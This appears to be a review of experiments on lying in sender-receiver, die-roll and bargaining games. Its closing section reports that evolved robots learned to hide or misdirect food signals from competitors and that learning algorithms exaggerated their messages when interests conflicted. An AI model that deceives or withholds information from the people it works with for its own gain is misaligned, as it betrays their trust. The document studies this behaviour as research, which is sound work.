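If people avoid lying only because it hurts someone, they should be willing to tell a lie that leaves everyone better off, which economists call a Pareto white lie. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) told 102 senders that a die had come up 2. Each sender then reported a number to a receiver, who chose a number in turn. Both players would get $20 if the receiver chose 2, and $30 if the receiver chose any other number. Only the sender knew these amounts.

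In an experiment by Erat and Gneezy, senders could earn themselves and the receiver an extra $10 each by lying, provided the receiver believed the message. Yet 35 per cent told the truth. Erat and Gneezy took this as evidence of a pure aversion to lying, one that doesn't depend on the consequences.

This conclusion assumes that the honest senders expected receivers to believe them. If they expected disbelief, telling the truth was more likely to make the receiver miss the 2. Suppose the receiver follows the message with probability f and otherwise picks one of the other five numbers at random. The receiver then picks the 2 with probability f after a true message and (1 − f)/5 after a false one, so lying pays better whenever f is above 1/6.

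Vanberg (2017), in *Who never tells a lie?*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with 106 senders and asked them afterwards what they had expected the receiver to do. This time 32 senders, or 30 per cent, told the truth. Of these, 24 expected the receiver to choose a different number, and 19 of them said they had picked their message to get the highest payoff. The other eight expected the receiver to follow the message, but three of them said they had chosen at random. Vanberg estimated that between 6 and 16 per cent of senders had a pure aversion to lying, depending on how he treated the doubtful cases.

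People had no financial reason to answer the questionnaire carefully, and some may have made up a reason afterwards. If the honest senders expected disbelief, they probably misjudged their receivers. In two similar experiments, receivers followed the message 71 and 74 per cent of the time. If receivers followed it 75 per cent of the time, the truth would earn each player $22.50 on average and a lie $29.50.

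Vanberg therefore designed a game in which senders could be more confident of being believed. Both members of a pair always received the same payoff, and both knew this. The instructions called them a team, and they played eight rounds together, swapping roles halfway through. In some rounds they each earned €12 if the receiver named the number on the die and €6 otherwise. In others the amounts were reversed, and only the sender knew which version applied.

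The senders told the truth when a correct guess paid more, but all 36 participants lied every time when a wrong guess paid more, for a total of 72 lies. In a second experiment with 40 people, receivers could first announce whether they would follow the message, and every sender chose the message that paid best given that announcement.

These results are hard to explain if many people follow a rule against ever saying anything false. But the design may have changed what a false message meant. Teammates who know that their interests coincide may treat a wrong number as a useful signal and feel that they are cooperating, whereas Erat and Gneezy's senders would have been misleading a stranger. Vanberg interprets the results to mean that people can be committed to honesty in general and still make an exception where the rule plainly serves no purpose.

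Studies using other designs disagree on whether people lie more readily when someone else also gains. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (Cartwright, Xue and Brown, 2021) reviewed 13 studies of lies that benefit both the liar and another person, and found significant aversion to such lies in ten. Nine of the studies allowed a comparison with selfish lies, and people were more willing to tell the mutually beneficial kind in five and no more willing in four. In the paper's own coin-tossing experiment in Britain and China, many participants inflated their reports slightly but did not tell the lie that would have maximised payoffs, and they were no more willing to lie when another person also gained.

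### Revealing less as interests diverge

Gneezy's senders had to choose between the truth and one particular lie, and their receivers knew nothing about their motives. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) gave both players full knowledge of the payoffs, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. That model predicts that senders will reveal less as their interests diverge further from the receiver's.

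The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, all equally likely) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most when the action matched the secret number. The sender earned most when the action exceeded the secret number by an amount called the bias, which Cai and Wang set at one of four levels. No two people played together more than once.

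They measured communication by correlations, which are 1 when two quantities move perfectly together and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the secret number and the message indicates how informative senders were, and the correlation between the message and the action indicates how far receivers relied on it. The predictions below come from the most informative equilibrium at each bias.

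| Bias | Number and message: predicted | Observed | Message and action: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Both correlations fell as the bias rose, as the theory predicts. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more than they would in equilibrium, and receivers trusted them more. At a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, so the expected secret number after a message of "5" should have been 5. The actual average was 3.25. Senders who saw a 1 wanted the receiver to choose 5, and they sent 44 per cent of the "5" messages. Senders who saw a 5 sent another 29 per cent.

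Cai and Wang explain this pattern by how many steps ahead people think. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who thinks one step ahead claims the number he wants the receiver to choose, and a receiver who expects this subtracts the bias from the claim. Cai and Wang could place about three quarters of their participants at some level of this kind. When the two players' levels don't match, the receiver can choose the wrong number, for example by subtracting the bias from an honest message. Such mismatches also explain why, at the middle two biases, receivers' actions tracked the secret number slightly less closely than in equilibrium, even though both sides were communicating more.

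Either an aversion to lying or limited foresight could produce over-communication, and these correlations alone can't separate the two. They also don't measure how often people lie, because a predictable exaggeration can still be informative, as in Kartik's model. The falling correlations show that conflict makes messages less informative, whereas Gneezy measured how often people lied.

Senders gained a little from deception in this game. At a bias of 4, they averaged 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium, while receivers averaged 65.8 instead of 71.6. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could have expected 71.6 points. Receivers therefore lost points by trusting the messages, even though they knew exactly what senders stood to gain. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that people learned to do better over a 31-round session.

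People transmit less information as preferences diverge, which Minozzi and Woon (2025) call a stylised fact of 25 years of experiments in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*. They find little or no support for the exact equilibrium predictions.

How far people over-communicate depends on the setting. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang also found over-communication among participants in Taiwan, but behaviour came closer to equilibrium when they cut the game from five possible states to three. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private motives address the same receiver. The senders exaggerated more and more over time, and communication broke down.

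### Lying about a die roll

Other experiments have no receiver. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012) asked people to roll a die in private and report the result. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. Payment depended only on the report, so a lie could succeed even if nobody believed it. The task therefore measures willingness to lie for money with very little deception involved.

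The experimenters couldn't identify individual liars, but they could estimate how many people were honest. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, so the people who reported one were presumably honest. An honest person rolls a 6 one time in six, so the share of honest people should be about six times the share who reported a 6. About 6.4 per cent did, so an estimated 39 per cent were honest. Roughly 20 per cent told the most profitable lie, and many of the rest told a less profitable one, such as claiming a 4 when a 5 would have paid more.

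A strict two-type account has trouble with these partial lies. Someone who lies whenever it brings a preferred outcome should claim the top prize.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that used tasks of this kind. To compare them, they used a standardised report, which gives the average report's distance above the honest average as a fraction of the greatest possible distance:

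r = (m − t) / (tₘₐₓ − t)

Here m is the average report, t is the average that honest people would report, and tₘₐₓ is the highest possible report. For a die that pays its face value, t is 3.5 and tₘₐₓ is 6. If a group reports 4.2 on average, r is 0.7/2.5, or 0.28. A group of honest people would score about 0, and one where everyone claimed a 6 would score 1.

On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues concluded from their own further experiments that a preference for being honest and a preference for being seen as honest best explain this restraint. The second preference could explain partial lies, since claiming the top prize looks more suspicious than claiming the next one down.

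### The size of the prize and the kind of task

Larger stakes had little effect on these private reports. Abeler and colleagues found no clear change in average reports as the largest possible prize rose from a few cents to $50. Gerlach and colleagues found that larger rewards went with more dishonesty in sender-receiver games, but not in the tasks without a receiver.

Hurkens and Kartik's reasoning offers one explanation for the difference. In a sender-receiver game, a larger prize for the sender also changes how money is split between the two players. When the sender's payoff from option B rose from $6 to $15 in Gneezy's experiment, the share of people who wanted that split rose from 42 to 90 per cent, and lying rose with it. Someone reporting a die roll to an experimenter already prefers more money to less, so raising the prize gives few more people a reason to lie. The effects of a larger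 prize may also cancel out. It is more tempting, but Mazar and colleagues have argued that it also makes it harder to lie and still think of oneself as honest, and Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that the fear of exposure grows with the stakes.

The effect of harm also depends on the task. In sender-receiver games, several studies have confirmed that people lie less when the lie costs the receiver more. In die-roll and coin-flip tasks, behaviour did not seem to change when experimenters took a participant's dishonest gain from another participant's money. There are exceptions among sender-receiver games too. Lightle (2013) had participants play analysts who advised an investor about a company's value. Over the range of values where the two versions of the game differed, 75 per cent of analysts' messages were false when an investment would benefit both sides, and 74 per cent when it would hurt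 the investor.

Tasks also differ in how much liars exaggerate. In the matrix task, participants search grids for two numbers that add up to 10 and pay themselves for each grid they say they have solved. Gerlach and colleagues found that a similar percentage of people lie in this task as in die-roll tasks, but die-roll liars exaggerate much more, possibly because a top score on a puzzle is less believable than a lucky roll. Some false reports of solved puzzles may also be honest mistakes.

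These comparisons across studies need some caution because the experiments differed in much more than stakes and task. Gerlach and colleagues also found substantial evidence of publication bias for almost all their measures of dishonesty, and journals have since retracted several papers on dishonesty after allegations of data fraud.

Of the payoff features researchers have varied, conflict of interest has the most dependable effect, at least on how much information people pass on. The sender's gain and the receiver's loss predict lying well in sender-receiver games, where they determine who would want the dishonest outcome, but much less well in private reports. There is also only weak evidence that people lie more readily when the other side benefits too. The absolute size of the prize is the weakest predictor, and someone who reports a die roll honestly for a dollar will probably do so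 for fifty.

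## Do people lie less when they may be doubted, caught or met again?

Senders in Gneezy's experiment could lie without much risk. Most expected the receiver to believe them, the receiver never learned whether the message was true, and the two did not meet again. Other experiments changed these conditions, and in some of them people told fewer lies but did not deceive any less.

### Telling the truth to be disbelieved

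Sutter's repeat of Gneezy's experiment showed that a sender who expects not to be believed can mislead by telling the truth. His working paper, *Deception through telling the truth?!* (2007), reports on 285 pairs in Germany, who played the three versions for euros. As before, option B favoured the sender.

| Version | Sent the false message | Sent the true message but expected the receiver to choose B | All senders who expected B |
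|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 25% | 67% |
| 2 | 35% | 28% | 61% |
| 3 | 59% | 32% | 89% |

The last column leaves out the few senders who lied but expected the receiver to disbelieve them. If everyone who expected to get option B was trying to deceive, counting only false messages misses deceivers who make up between a quarter and a third of all senders. In the third version, where the sender stood to gain €10, only 9 per cent told the truth and expected the receiver to act on it.

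Most senders who told the truth in order to mislead were wrong to expect disbelief, as their receivers followed the message 72 per cent of the time. In the third version, receivers followed it 74 per cent of the time. At that rate, a false message would earn the sender €12.40 on average and a true one €7.60.

However, some senders who expect to be disbelieved might tell the truth on principle rather than to mislead. To test this, Sutter put another 342 people into teams of two or three and filmed the sending teams as they talked. Of the 37 teams that sent the true message while expecting the receivers to choose B, 34 said explicitly that the truth would earn them more because the other team would not believe it. The other three chose it to avoid lying. Because only teams were filmed, the motives of people who decided alone can only be inferred.

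Teams sent false messages much less often than individuals did, with only 23 to 25 per cent of teams lying in each version. But 68 to 88 per cent of teams expected the receiver to choose B, about the same as among individuals. Teams thought the receiver would follow their message only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for individual senders. Teams thus expected more doubt and lied less, but they tried to deceive the receiver about as often as individuals did.

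Telling the truth in the hope of being disbelieved works best with two options, because a receiver who disbelieves a message about one will take the other. With three, a suspicious receiver wouldn't know which of the remaining two to pick. Even with two options, senders can keep second-guessing receivers indefinitely. Some teams realised that receivers might anticipate the trick and believe them, which would make lying the better choice again, but every team that discussed this still sent the truth.

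### When the other side's belief is worth money

Bargainers often know something that would change the other side's offer. In *An instrumental approach to deception in bargaining* (2011), Koning studied such cases using an ultimatum game, in which an allocator proposed how to divide 100 chips and a recipient accepted or rejected the proposal. Each chip was worth 8 cents to the recipient and 4 cents to the allocator, but only the recipient knew this. Before the allocator made an offer, the recipient could either report the true values or claim that a chip was worth 4 cents to both.

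The claim matters if the allocator wants to be fair, or fears that the recipient will reject an unfair offer. An allocator who knows the true values can split the money equally by offering about 33 chips, which gives each side roughly €2.67. An allocator who believes the lie would offer 50 chips, which gives the recipient €4 and the allocator €2, so the lie earns the recipient about €1.33 more.

Koning also varied how much harm a rejection would do. A strong recipient who rejected an offer kept nine tenths of their proposed share and left the allocator with one tenth of theirs. For weak recipients the fractions were reversed, so rejecting an offer of 30 chips left them with 3 and the allocator with 63. In the first experiment, 49 per cent of weak recipients lied, compared with 27 per cent of strong ones. In the second, 17 of 21 weak recipients lied, compared with 9 of 22 strong ones.

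The second experiment also put some participants in the allocator's role, with the same opportunity to understate what the chips were worth to them. About half lied, in both weak and strong positions. Weak allocators instead made better offers, averaging 56 chips compared with 35 from strong ones. Koning concludes that people resort to deception when they have no other effective way to get a reasonable outcome. A weak recipient can't threaten the allocator or make an offer, and so can only try to influence what the allocator believes.

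Participants in these experiments unknowingly faced computer programs as opponents, and everyone received a flat €3. The results therefore show how people respond to gains they read about. In negotiation experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues (2005), deception significantly distorted its targets' beliefs, influenced their decisions, and raised the deceivers' profits at the targets' expense.

People's beliefs about their opponent also affect whether they lie. *Social motives and strategic misrepresentation in social decision making* (Steinel and De Dreu, 2004) reports four experiments in which participants were asked to inform a decision maker whose choice would affect them both. Participants gave less accurate and more false information to a decision maker who seemed competitive, especially if they were prosocial, meaning they cared about equality and the joint payoff as well as their own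 gain.

Koning found the same pattern in a game with three possible divisions of points. One gave the participant 500 and the opponent 200, another reversed these amounts, and the third gave both 400. The opponent would choose a division, but knew only what the participant reported about the three. Among prosocial participants, 27 of 32 lied to an opponent who appeared selfish, and 14 of 32 to one who appeared prosocial. Selfish participants lied to almost everyone. Prosocial participants who lied mostly exaggerated how attractive the equal division was.

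The payoffs were identical whichever opponent a participant faced. But a prosocial opponent would probably choose the equal division anyway, so a prosocial participant did not need to lie to get it. Conflict of interest therefore depends partly on what each side thinks the other wants, and people who are usually honest may lie to protect themselves. In separate experiments on information sharing, Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010) found that prosocial people consistently revealed important private information honestly, whereas selfish people concealed it or lied about it.

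### Reluctance to disappoint

A receiver's beliefs may also matter to the sender for a reason other than money. Charness and Dufwenberg's theory of guilt aversion holds that people dislike leaving someone with less than they think that person expected. A simple version subtracts a cost from the sender's own payoff:

guilt = γ × max(0, e − π)

Here, e is what the sender thinks the receiver expects to earn, π is what the receiver actually earns, and γ is how strongly the sender feels guilt.

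Suppose a sender in Gneezy's game thinks that the receiver expects 10 and will believe any message. In the first version, the receiver gets 6 after the truth and 5 after a lie, so lying raises the shortfall only from 4 to 5. In the second, the receiver gets 15 after the truth, more than expected, but a lie leaves a shortfall of 5. Lying gains the sender 1 in both versions, so the sender lies if γ is below 1 in the first but only if it is below 1/5 in the second. In the third version, lying gains the sender 10 for the same shortfall of 5, so the sender lies if γ is below 2. Lying should therefore be most common in the third version and least common in the second. Both Gneezy and Sutter found this order, though lying rates in Sutter's first two versions did not differ significantly.

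Concern for the receiver's payoff could also produce this order, but it differs from guilt aversion when the receiver expects very little. If the sender thought the receiver expected only 5, no lie in the game would cause guilt, but a lie could still cost the receiver money. Guilt aversion also fits Vanberg's experiment, in which teammates lied freely when the lie earned both of them more. It does not easily explain why people report a private die roll honestly, since they have no other player to disappoint.

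Lundquist and colleagues (2009), in *The aversion to lying*, let a seller who privately knew her own skill send a buyer a written message before they bargained, and varied the strength of the message. People were more averse to lying when the lie was larger and when the message was a stronger promise. A stronger promise presumably leads the buyer to expect more, as guilt aversion requires, but the effect of size would also follow from a cost of lying that rises with the distance from the truth, as in Kartik's model. Sellers lied least when they wrote their messages freely. Experiments that have people choose between ready-made sentences may therefore find more lying than occurs in ordinary conversation.

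### Exposure and retaliation

Disclosure can come before or after the receiver acts. Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, compared the two in an experiment with 110 pairs of students. The same pairs played four ultimatum games over sums of $27, $47, $25 and $13, and each person kept the same role. The recipient sent a message before each offer, and the allocator sent one with the offer. A recipient who rejected the allocator's offer got a fallback payment of $1 to $5. In some pairs the recipient knew the sum the allocator was dividing. In others the recipient learned it only after the second and fourth rounds, or never. The experimenters varied the allocator's knowledge of the fallback payment in the same way.

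Coders gave a message 0 if it was honest, 1 if it was misleading and 2 if it was an outright lie. Allocators averaged 0.07 when the recipient already knew the sum, 0.33 when the recipient would learn it later, and 0.43 when the recipient never would. Recipients' messages about their fallback payment averaged 0.06, 0.25 and 0.26 in the matching conditions. Players thus deceived very little when the other side knew the truth before the decision, as belief dependence predicts. Later disclosure made much less difference, and it is uncertain how many players were thinking about it during the first two rounds.

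Overall, both sides deceived in about 14 per cent of their opportunities. Allocators told 48 outright lies and used 12 subtler deceptions, while recipients told 23 outright lies and used 38 subtler deceptions.

Retaliation was fairly common and cost the recipients money. Eleven recipients learned after the second round that the allocator had deceived them, and only 36 per cent of them accepted the next offer, compared with 79 per cent of the 14 who were also deceived but never found out. The exposed liars offered no less, averaging $12.50 of the $25, and a recipient who turned this down got $5. Recipients who had discovered a lie earned an average of $6.45 in that round, compared with $11.05 for those who had not. The groups are small, and the combined effect of lying and exposure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

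Being exposed had little visible effect on the liars. Exposed liars raised their offers by 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for liars who were not exposed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a few apologised.

This experiment is better evidence of retaliation than of deterrence. The players expected only two rounds, and those in the disclosure conditions learned the truth after both were over. The experimenter announced two more rounds only afterwards, so nobody could have held back from lying in the first two for fear of what would happen in the third. Deceptive messages fell from 79 in the first two rounds to 42 in the last two, but the later sums were also smaller.

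The same problem limits what we can learn from the experiment about final rounds. In the second round, allocators offered about 45 per cent of the sum to recipients who knew its size and 38 or 39 per cent to those who didn't. Boles and colleagues attribute this to the size of the stake, which was the largest at $47, but the players also believed that this was their last round. In the fourth round, which really was the last and had the smallest sum, $13, allocators made their most generous offers, averaging 51 per cent. A known ending evidently doesn't always make people greedy, and in an ultimatum game allocators still risk having their final offer rejected.

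### Meeting the same person again

Many people are honest even when they don't expect to meet again. Dufwenberg, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Honesty in the City*, found that taxi drivers in Mexico City were highly trustworthy in a setting without repeat business or reputation effects, even when the passenger had haggled over the price. However, van Beest and colleagues (2011) list facing a stranger among the conditions under which earlier studies found more deception. Strangers and acquaintances differ in affection and trust as well as in the chance of meeting again, so a test of whether that chance affects lying has to hold affection and trust constant.

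Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, ran such a test with anonymous players. In each round, a project is equally likely to be good or bad. The sender learns which it is and advises the receiver to invest or not. The receiver can then invest fully, partially or not at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sender earns 1 from full investment, 1/3 from partial investment and 0 from none, whether the project is good or bad. The receiver earns 1 for investing fully in a good project or staying out of a bad one, and 2/3 for investing partially in either. At the end of the round, the receiver learns whether the project was good or bad.

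Some participants kept the same partner throughout a game, and others changed partners every round. According to the paper's online appendix (2019), senders with a fixed partner admitted that a project was bad about 32 per cent of the time, and those with changing partners 21 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant. In most pairs, the sender came to recommend almost every project and the receiver invested partially, which is close to what game theorists call babbling, where messages carry no information.

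In theory, senders could be much more honest than this, but only if the receiver gives up some of the benefit. The game had no known last round, and with its discount factor of 3/4, all future rounds together are worth three times the average round. Suppose the project is bad, the sender has been honest so far, and any lie leads to babbling from then on, which gives the sender a payoff of 1/3 per round.

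- **The receiver makes full use of honest advice.** The sender earns 1 from good projects and 0 from bad ones, or 1/2 on average. Honesty is worth 0 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and a lie is worth 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. The sender lies.
- **The receiver invests partially even in projects that the sender admits are bad.** The sender now earns 1/3 from bad projects and 2/3 on average. Honesty is worth 1/3 + 3 × 2/3, or about 2.33, and a lie is still worth 2. The sender tells the truth.

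Wilson and Vespa call the partial investment in a bad project an information rent, since the receiver knowingly makes a poor choice in return for honest advice. The receiver still earns 5/6 on average, more than the 2/3 from babbling, where the advice carries no information.

Few pairs found this arrangement without help. Among fixed partners in the last eight games of each session, receivers responded to 56 per cent of honest warnings by not investing at all, which left the sender with nothing for that round. Other versions of the experiment, all with fixed partners, show what was missing:

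| Version | Senders honest about bad projects | Receivers who invested partially after a warning | Good projects with full investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 26% | 39% | 28% |
| Receiver also sees what the sender would have advised for the other kind of project | 32% | 38% | 35% |
| Players can transfer money | 57% | 12% | 52% |
| Players can chat beforehand | 80% | 73% | 86% |

The second version separates the effect of feedback from that of meeting again. In the basic version, a receiver can't tell an honest sender from a dishonest one until a bad project comes up, because both recommend the good ones. The second version removes this delay by revealing the sender's full strategy after every round, but this barely changed behaviour. Most receivers didn't reward honesty, even though they had enough information to do so.

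Chat let the players agree on terms. About three quarters of the 180 conversations that Wilson and Vespa had coded mentioned the information-rent arrangement, but only about 7 per cent of those specified a punishment for breaking it.

Senders' earnings are consistent with this. Among senders with fixed partners, those who lied about a bad project in the first round earned 1.29 over the game on the appendix's scale, and those who admitted it was bad earned 1.24. With changing partners, those who lied earned 1.39 and those who admitted it earned 0.80. Senders chose whether to lie, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but keeping the same partner seems to have removed most of the profit from lying without making honesty more profitable.

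Wilson and Vespa contrast their results with the over-communication that researchers usually find in single meetings. The game itself, rather than repetition, probably explains much of this difference, because senders with changing partners also lied most of the time.

### Honest until it matters

*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) used a game in which a receiver faced the same sender for 20 rounds, one of which was worth more than the others. In each round, the sender reported on the true state of affairs, and the receiver acted on a belief about it and then learned whether the sender had lied. Some senders were machines that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong.

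In the published version, the fifth round was the important one. Human senders often told the truth in the first four rounds and lied in the fifth, much more often than the standard equilibrium predicts for players who reason correctly about each other's strategies. In Sobel's theory, a dishonest adviser follows the same plan. This was not a last-round effect, because 15 rounds remained and the liars gave up trust that still had some value in order to use it when it was worth most.

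Receivers may fall for this because, like the count-based learner, they overlook the order of the other player's moves. Suppose one sender in five is a machine. A receiver who knows that human senders lie about half the time might assume that they do so at random in every round. A human would then have a 1 in 16 chance of telling four truths in a row, so four truths would raise the probability that the sender is a machine from 20 to 80 per cent. But if all the human senders wait until the fifth round to lie, the probability is still 20 per cent.

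The tactic works only if receivers learn after each round whether the sender lied. Without that feedback, four early truths would not increase trust, and the sender might as well lie from the start. Immediate disclosure can therefore encourage honesty in small matters and make a later lie more convincing. A lie also damages a sender's reputation only if it is revealed, so a sender who cares about reputation may prefer claims that nobody can check.

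A large enough project would make lying worthwhile in Wilson and Vespa's game, like the fleet order in the car dealer's case. Under the information-rent arrangement, honesty about a bad project s times the usual size is worth s/3 + 2 and a lie is worth s + 1, so lying is better for the sender when s is above 1.5. On ordinary projects, the threat of losing the receiver's trust keeps the sender honest if the receiver discovers lies, reacts to them and rewards honest warnings. If the sender knows that a larger project is coming, honesty on the earlier ones also benefits the sender by making the big lie believable. A receiver who also knows it is coming can protect himself by ignoring the sender's advice on that project, however good the sender's record.

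## Do agents that learn from reward alone come to deceive?

People come to an experiment already knowing a language, and many of them dislike lying. A learning agent can start without any language or aversion to lying. Researchers give it random initial settings, a way to signal, such as a coloured light or a set of arbitrary symbols, and a score to maximise. If it then starts to mislead others, it can't have copied the habit from people, so the cause must be the reward and the way the agent learns.

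### Robots that compete for food

An early demonstration used small robots on tracks. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten of them in a square arena, three metres across, with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. Every robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. There was no penalty for using the light, but a robot that attracted others to the food could lower its own score, because only eight robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed each other away.

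A tiny neural network controlled each robot, linking ten inputs directly to the two tracks and the light. Thirty genes set the strengths of these links. The genes began with random values, so the first robots could not find food or signal usefully. Floreano and colleagues bred 500 generations in simulation, combining and mutating the genes of successful robots, and then ran the evolved networks on real robots.

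The experiment varied how far the robots' interests conflicted. The ten robots in a colony were either clones or unrelated, and selection favoured either the best fifth of individual robots or all the robots in the best fifth of colonies. A clone that helps its neighbours helps copies of its own genes. Under colony selection, a robot's genes survive only if the whole colony does well. Unrelated robots under individual selection had neither of these reasons to share food, so only they gained by keeping it to themselves. Each of the four combinations was run 20 times.

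In the three combinations with shared interests, colonies scored higher with working lights than without. Among clones under colony selection, robots came to signal near the food in 12 of the 20 runs, and other robots approached the light. In the other eight runs, they signalled near the poison, and other robots usually avoided the light. Signalling near the food produced a higher average score (260 compared with 197), but no colony switched systems in the last 200 generations. If a single robot had changed where it signalled, it would have misled neighbours that still responded in the old way.

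Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up far from the food, and their colonies did worse than colonies without lights. Yet in 17 of the 20 runs, robots approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots at first flashed at random, and as more of them gathered at the food, more light came from there, so approaching it helped robots find food. A robot could then draw competitors away by lighting up somewhere else. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits this account, since the light had become a poor guide to food.

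Deception thus evolved only where interests conflicted. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review of later work, reports that swarms do better at their assigned task when each robot's interest is closely aligned with the group's welfare. The 2007 experiment can't show how deception changes with the degree of conflict, because it compared only four combinations and deception appeared in just one.

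### Why the signal never disappeared

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. They first made the robots flash at random half the time. Within about ten generations, the robots had evolved to approach blue light, because it was brightest where others had gathered to feed. The robots were revealing where the food was without having evolved a signal for it.

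Mitri and colleagues then let the robots' use of their lights evolve. They measured information by how reliably the direction of the light indicated the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16 and had fallen sharply by generation 46, as robots used their lights less, especially near food. The robots were mainly concealing the food's location from competitors, rather than lighting up elsewhere, which could have sent them to the wrong place.

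Even after 500 generations, some robots still emitted light near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never emitted light there, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. On average, the robots were still slightly attracted to blue light.

Mitri and colleagues explain that this happened because the pressure to hide declined. Lighting up near food harms a robot only if other robots respond to the light. While the light was informative, robots approached it readily, so those that stayed dark fed with less competition and left more descendants. As dark robots became common, the light became less informative and robots responded to it less. Lighting up then did a robot little harm, and selection against it became too weak to remove the new mutations that kept switching the light back on. People's incentive to lie weakens in a similar way when others become less likely to believe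 them.

The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. Selection against the light was stronger when robots were more attracted to it, as predicted, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. In another test, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its usual level halfway through. Light near the food fell from 12 to 8 per cent of the time, so mutation had been maintaining part of it. However, the information available to other robots did not fall, because the robots had become better at foraging and more of them crowded around the food, where even a few lights revealed its location.

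### How two algorithms learn to talk

Unlike selection, which changes a population between generations, reinforcement learning changes an agent during its own experience. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, trained a sender and a receiver together on Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender wants the receiver's action to exceed the true state by the bias, b. Their version has six states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The sender has six messages with no initial meaning, and the receiver has eleven actions.

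Each algorithm keeps a table of estimated payoffs. The sender has one estimate, Q, for every pairing of a state with a message, and the receiver has one for every pairing of a message with an action. A round has five steps:

1. The computer draws a state at random and shows it only to the sender.
2. The sender picks a message, with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ). The temperature, τ, controls exploration. At a high temperature, the sender tries all messages about equally often, and at a low one it nearly always sends the message with the highest estimate.
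3. The receiver sees the message and picks an action by the same rule.
4. Both receive their payoffs, and each corrects the one estimate it has just used: new Q = old Q + α × (payoff − old Q).
5. The temperature falls slightly.

The learning rate, α, was 0.1 in the main simulations, so each estimate moved a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Suppose the state is 0.4, the bias is 0.2 and the receiver chooses 0.5. The sender wanted 0.6, so its payoff is −(0.5 − 0.6)², or −0.01. If it had valued that message at −0.05, its estimate rises to −0.046. At a temperature of 0.1, the sender is now only 4 per cent more likely to choose this message than one still valued at −0.05, but at 0.001 it is about 55 times more likely to do so. A small difference in experience therefore matters little early in training but can decide the outcome later.

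This rule doesn't refer to truth or to the receiver's beliefs. The messages also have no accepted meaning, so the sender can't tell a literal lie. Condorelli and Furlan instead measured how much of the uncertainty about the state a message removes, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Both algorithms converged every time, usually to an equilibrium, and messages became less informative as the bias grew. Babbling is the only equilibrium once the bias exceeds 0.3. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the algorithms reached either the most or the second most informative equilibrium.

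At smaller biases, the algorithms communicated less than they could have. Complete honesty remains an equilibrium up to a bias of about 0.1 and would make both sides better off, but the algorithms reached it only when the bias was almost zero. Letting them explore for longer brought them closer to the best equilibrium, so ending exploration too early can leave both sides worse off than they could be.

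Condorelli and Furlan write that people, too, tend to communicate slightly less than the most informative equilibrium allows. Cai and Wang's participants communicated more than it allows at every bias except the smallest. The algorithms may differ from these participants because, unlike people, they begin with no dislike of lying and no habit of taking messages literally.

The sender came closer to successful deception in one variation, where low states were more common than high ones. The receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, while the sender earned more than it would have from babbling. A receiver that played its best response could always avoid such a loss. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for the result, but suspect it arose because several of the receiver's actions were equally good.

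### When the receiver keeps up

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied the same game with a sender that learns by nearly the same rule, but a receiver that always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally. They have in mind something like a rental platform whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts who adapt to its advice faster than the algorithm changes. Each host is one of many, and so doesn't try to train the algorithm by rewarding or punishing its suggestions.

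Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender's strategy never settles if the bias is more than half the gap between neighbouring states. If the strategy did settle, it would have to be close to an equilibrium. But when interests conflict, every equilibrium is unstable under this kind of learning, so the probability of settling near one is zero.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and each state starts with its own message. In state 0.2 the sender wants an action of 0.3, so it learns to send the message for 0.3. The receiver now gets that message in both states and responds with their average, 0.25. In state 0.3 the sender wants 0.4, so this response is worse for it than the original 0.3, and it moves to a higher message. The receiver adjusts again, and the sender comes to exaggerate in higher states too.

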